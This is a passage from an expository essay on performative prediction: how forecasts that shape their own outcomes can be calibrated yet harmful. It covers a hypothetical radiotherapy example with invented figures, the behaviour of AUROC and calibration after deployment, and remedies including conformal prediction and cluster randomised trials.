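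Perdomo and colleagues proposed aiming for *performative stability*, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes of acting on them. But a forecast can be performatively stable and still be bad. If the chance of a bank run is always whatever a well-known forecaster announces, a forecast of 50% is calibrated but has the worst Brier score of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both perfectly accurate, but the bank survives only if the forecast is 0%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the largest possible prediction error on them.

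### Accurate and harmful

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this can hurt patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but theirs are the tumours that respond to it. The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

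| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat those the model favours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model now appears better at telling survivors from patients who die, because using it has widened the gap between the groups.

A model's AUROC can fall because treatment is working. If doctors start treating patients at high risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the model discriminates less well. Under van Amsterdam and colleagues' assumptions, whether a change in AUROC is good or bad depends on the earlier treatment policy and on who now gets treatment.

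| Earlier policy | Patients the model selects for treatment | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | High risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | High risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy policy, because the model still forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours when only 20% of those patients survive. But a successful treatment also makes a model miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its use did not change anyone's chances. Before deployment, each group's forecast equals its outcome rate under the old policy. If the forecast is still right afterwards, the rate is the same under the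 new policy, so either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment had no effect.

The proof assumes one yes-or-no feature, an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. With more features, benefits and harms could cancel out among patients who get the same forecast. The theorem also does not apply to outcomes the decision cannot affect, so a forecast of frost on the surrounding land can stay calibrated and still be very useful.

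In the sepsis test at the four health systems, clinicians received the alerts, so the alerts may have changed the outcomes used to evaluate them. The definition of sepsis required a laboratory culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ failure. An alert that prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics could help create the case it predicted, while one that led to early treatment could prevent organ failure and so count as a false alarm. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the net effect was small. The silent test avoided this problem.

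### What the remedies assume

Monitoring and recalibration assume that outcomes arrive soon enough, in sufficient numbers, and unaffected by the decisions. Suppose the true chance of frost doubles to 12% on nights when the model predicts 6%. A grower who raises the alarm after 11 or more frosts in 100 such nights would miss the doubling a third of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if the true chance were still 6%. With 50 such nights a year, the check takes two years.

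If the decisions alter the outcomes, the grower can still record some unaffected outcomes by leaving a few trees unprotected every night. A hospital cannot withhold an effective treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. These models need data or assumptions about what treatment does.

Conformal prediction can also adjust for shift by weighting each held-out case according to how common such cases have become. The grower built a 90% prediction set from 19 held-out evenings, three of which had frost. If frost is now twice as common, each frosty evening counts twice and each of the others about 0.8 times. This raises the score threshold from 0.70 to 0.96, so a forecast of a 6% chance of frost now gives a set that includes frost, and the grower protects the crop. The adjustment needs a good estimate of the new base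 rate and assumes label shift, an assumption that *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) states for its own version. Weights can also correct for a change in the mix of cases, under the same two conditions as reweighting the old records.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, enlarges its prediction sets after an outcome falls outside them and shrinks them slightly after an outcome falls inside. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen level, whatever kind of shift occurs. The method needs to see the outcomes, and its guarantee is only an average over time. If there are two possible outcomes, sets that contain both nine times out of ten and are empty the tenth time have 90% coverage but give no useful information. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against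 shift in advance, but someone has to guess how far conditions will move.

None of these methods measures whether using the model improves patients' outcomes. To measure that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which one randomly chosen group of clinicians has access to the model and another does not. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups' patients then includes every effect of the forecasts on treatment, whether or not the model is accurate.

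A trial assumes that the two groups do not influence each other and that later patients will resemble those in the trial. It also tests only one version of a model, used in one way, so a retrained model or a new threshold may need another trial. Trials are even harder in farming because all the farms in a region share the same weather, whereas patients' outcomes are largely separate. Adding more villages to a one-year trial would not show how the forecasts perform in a different kind of year.
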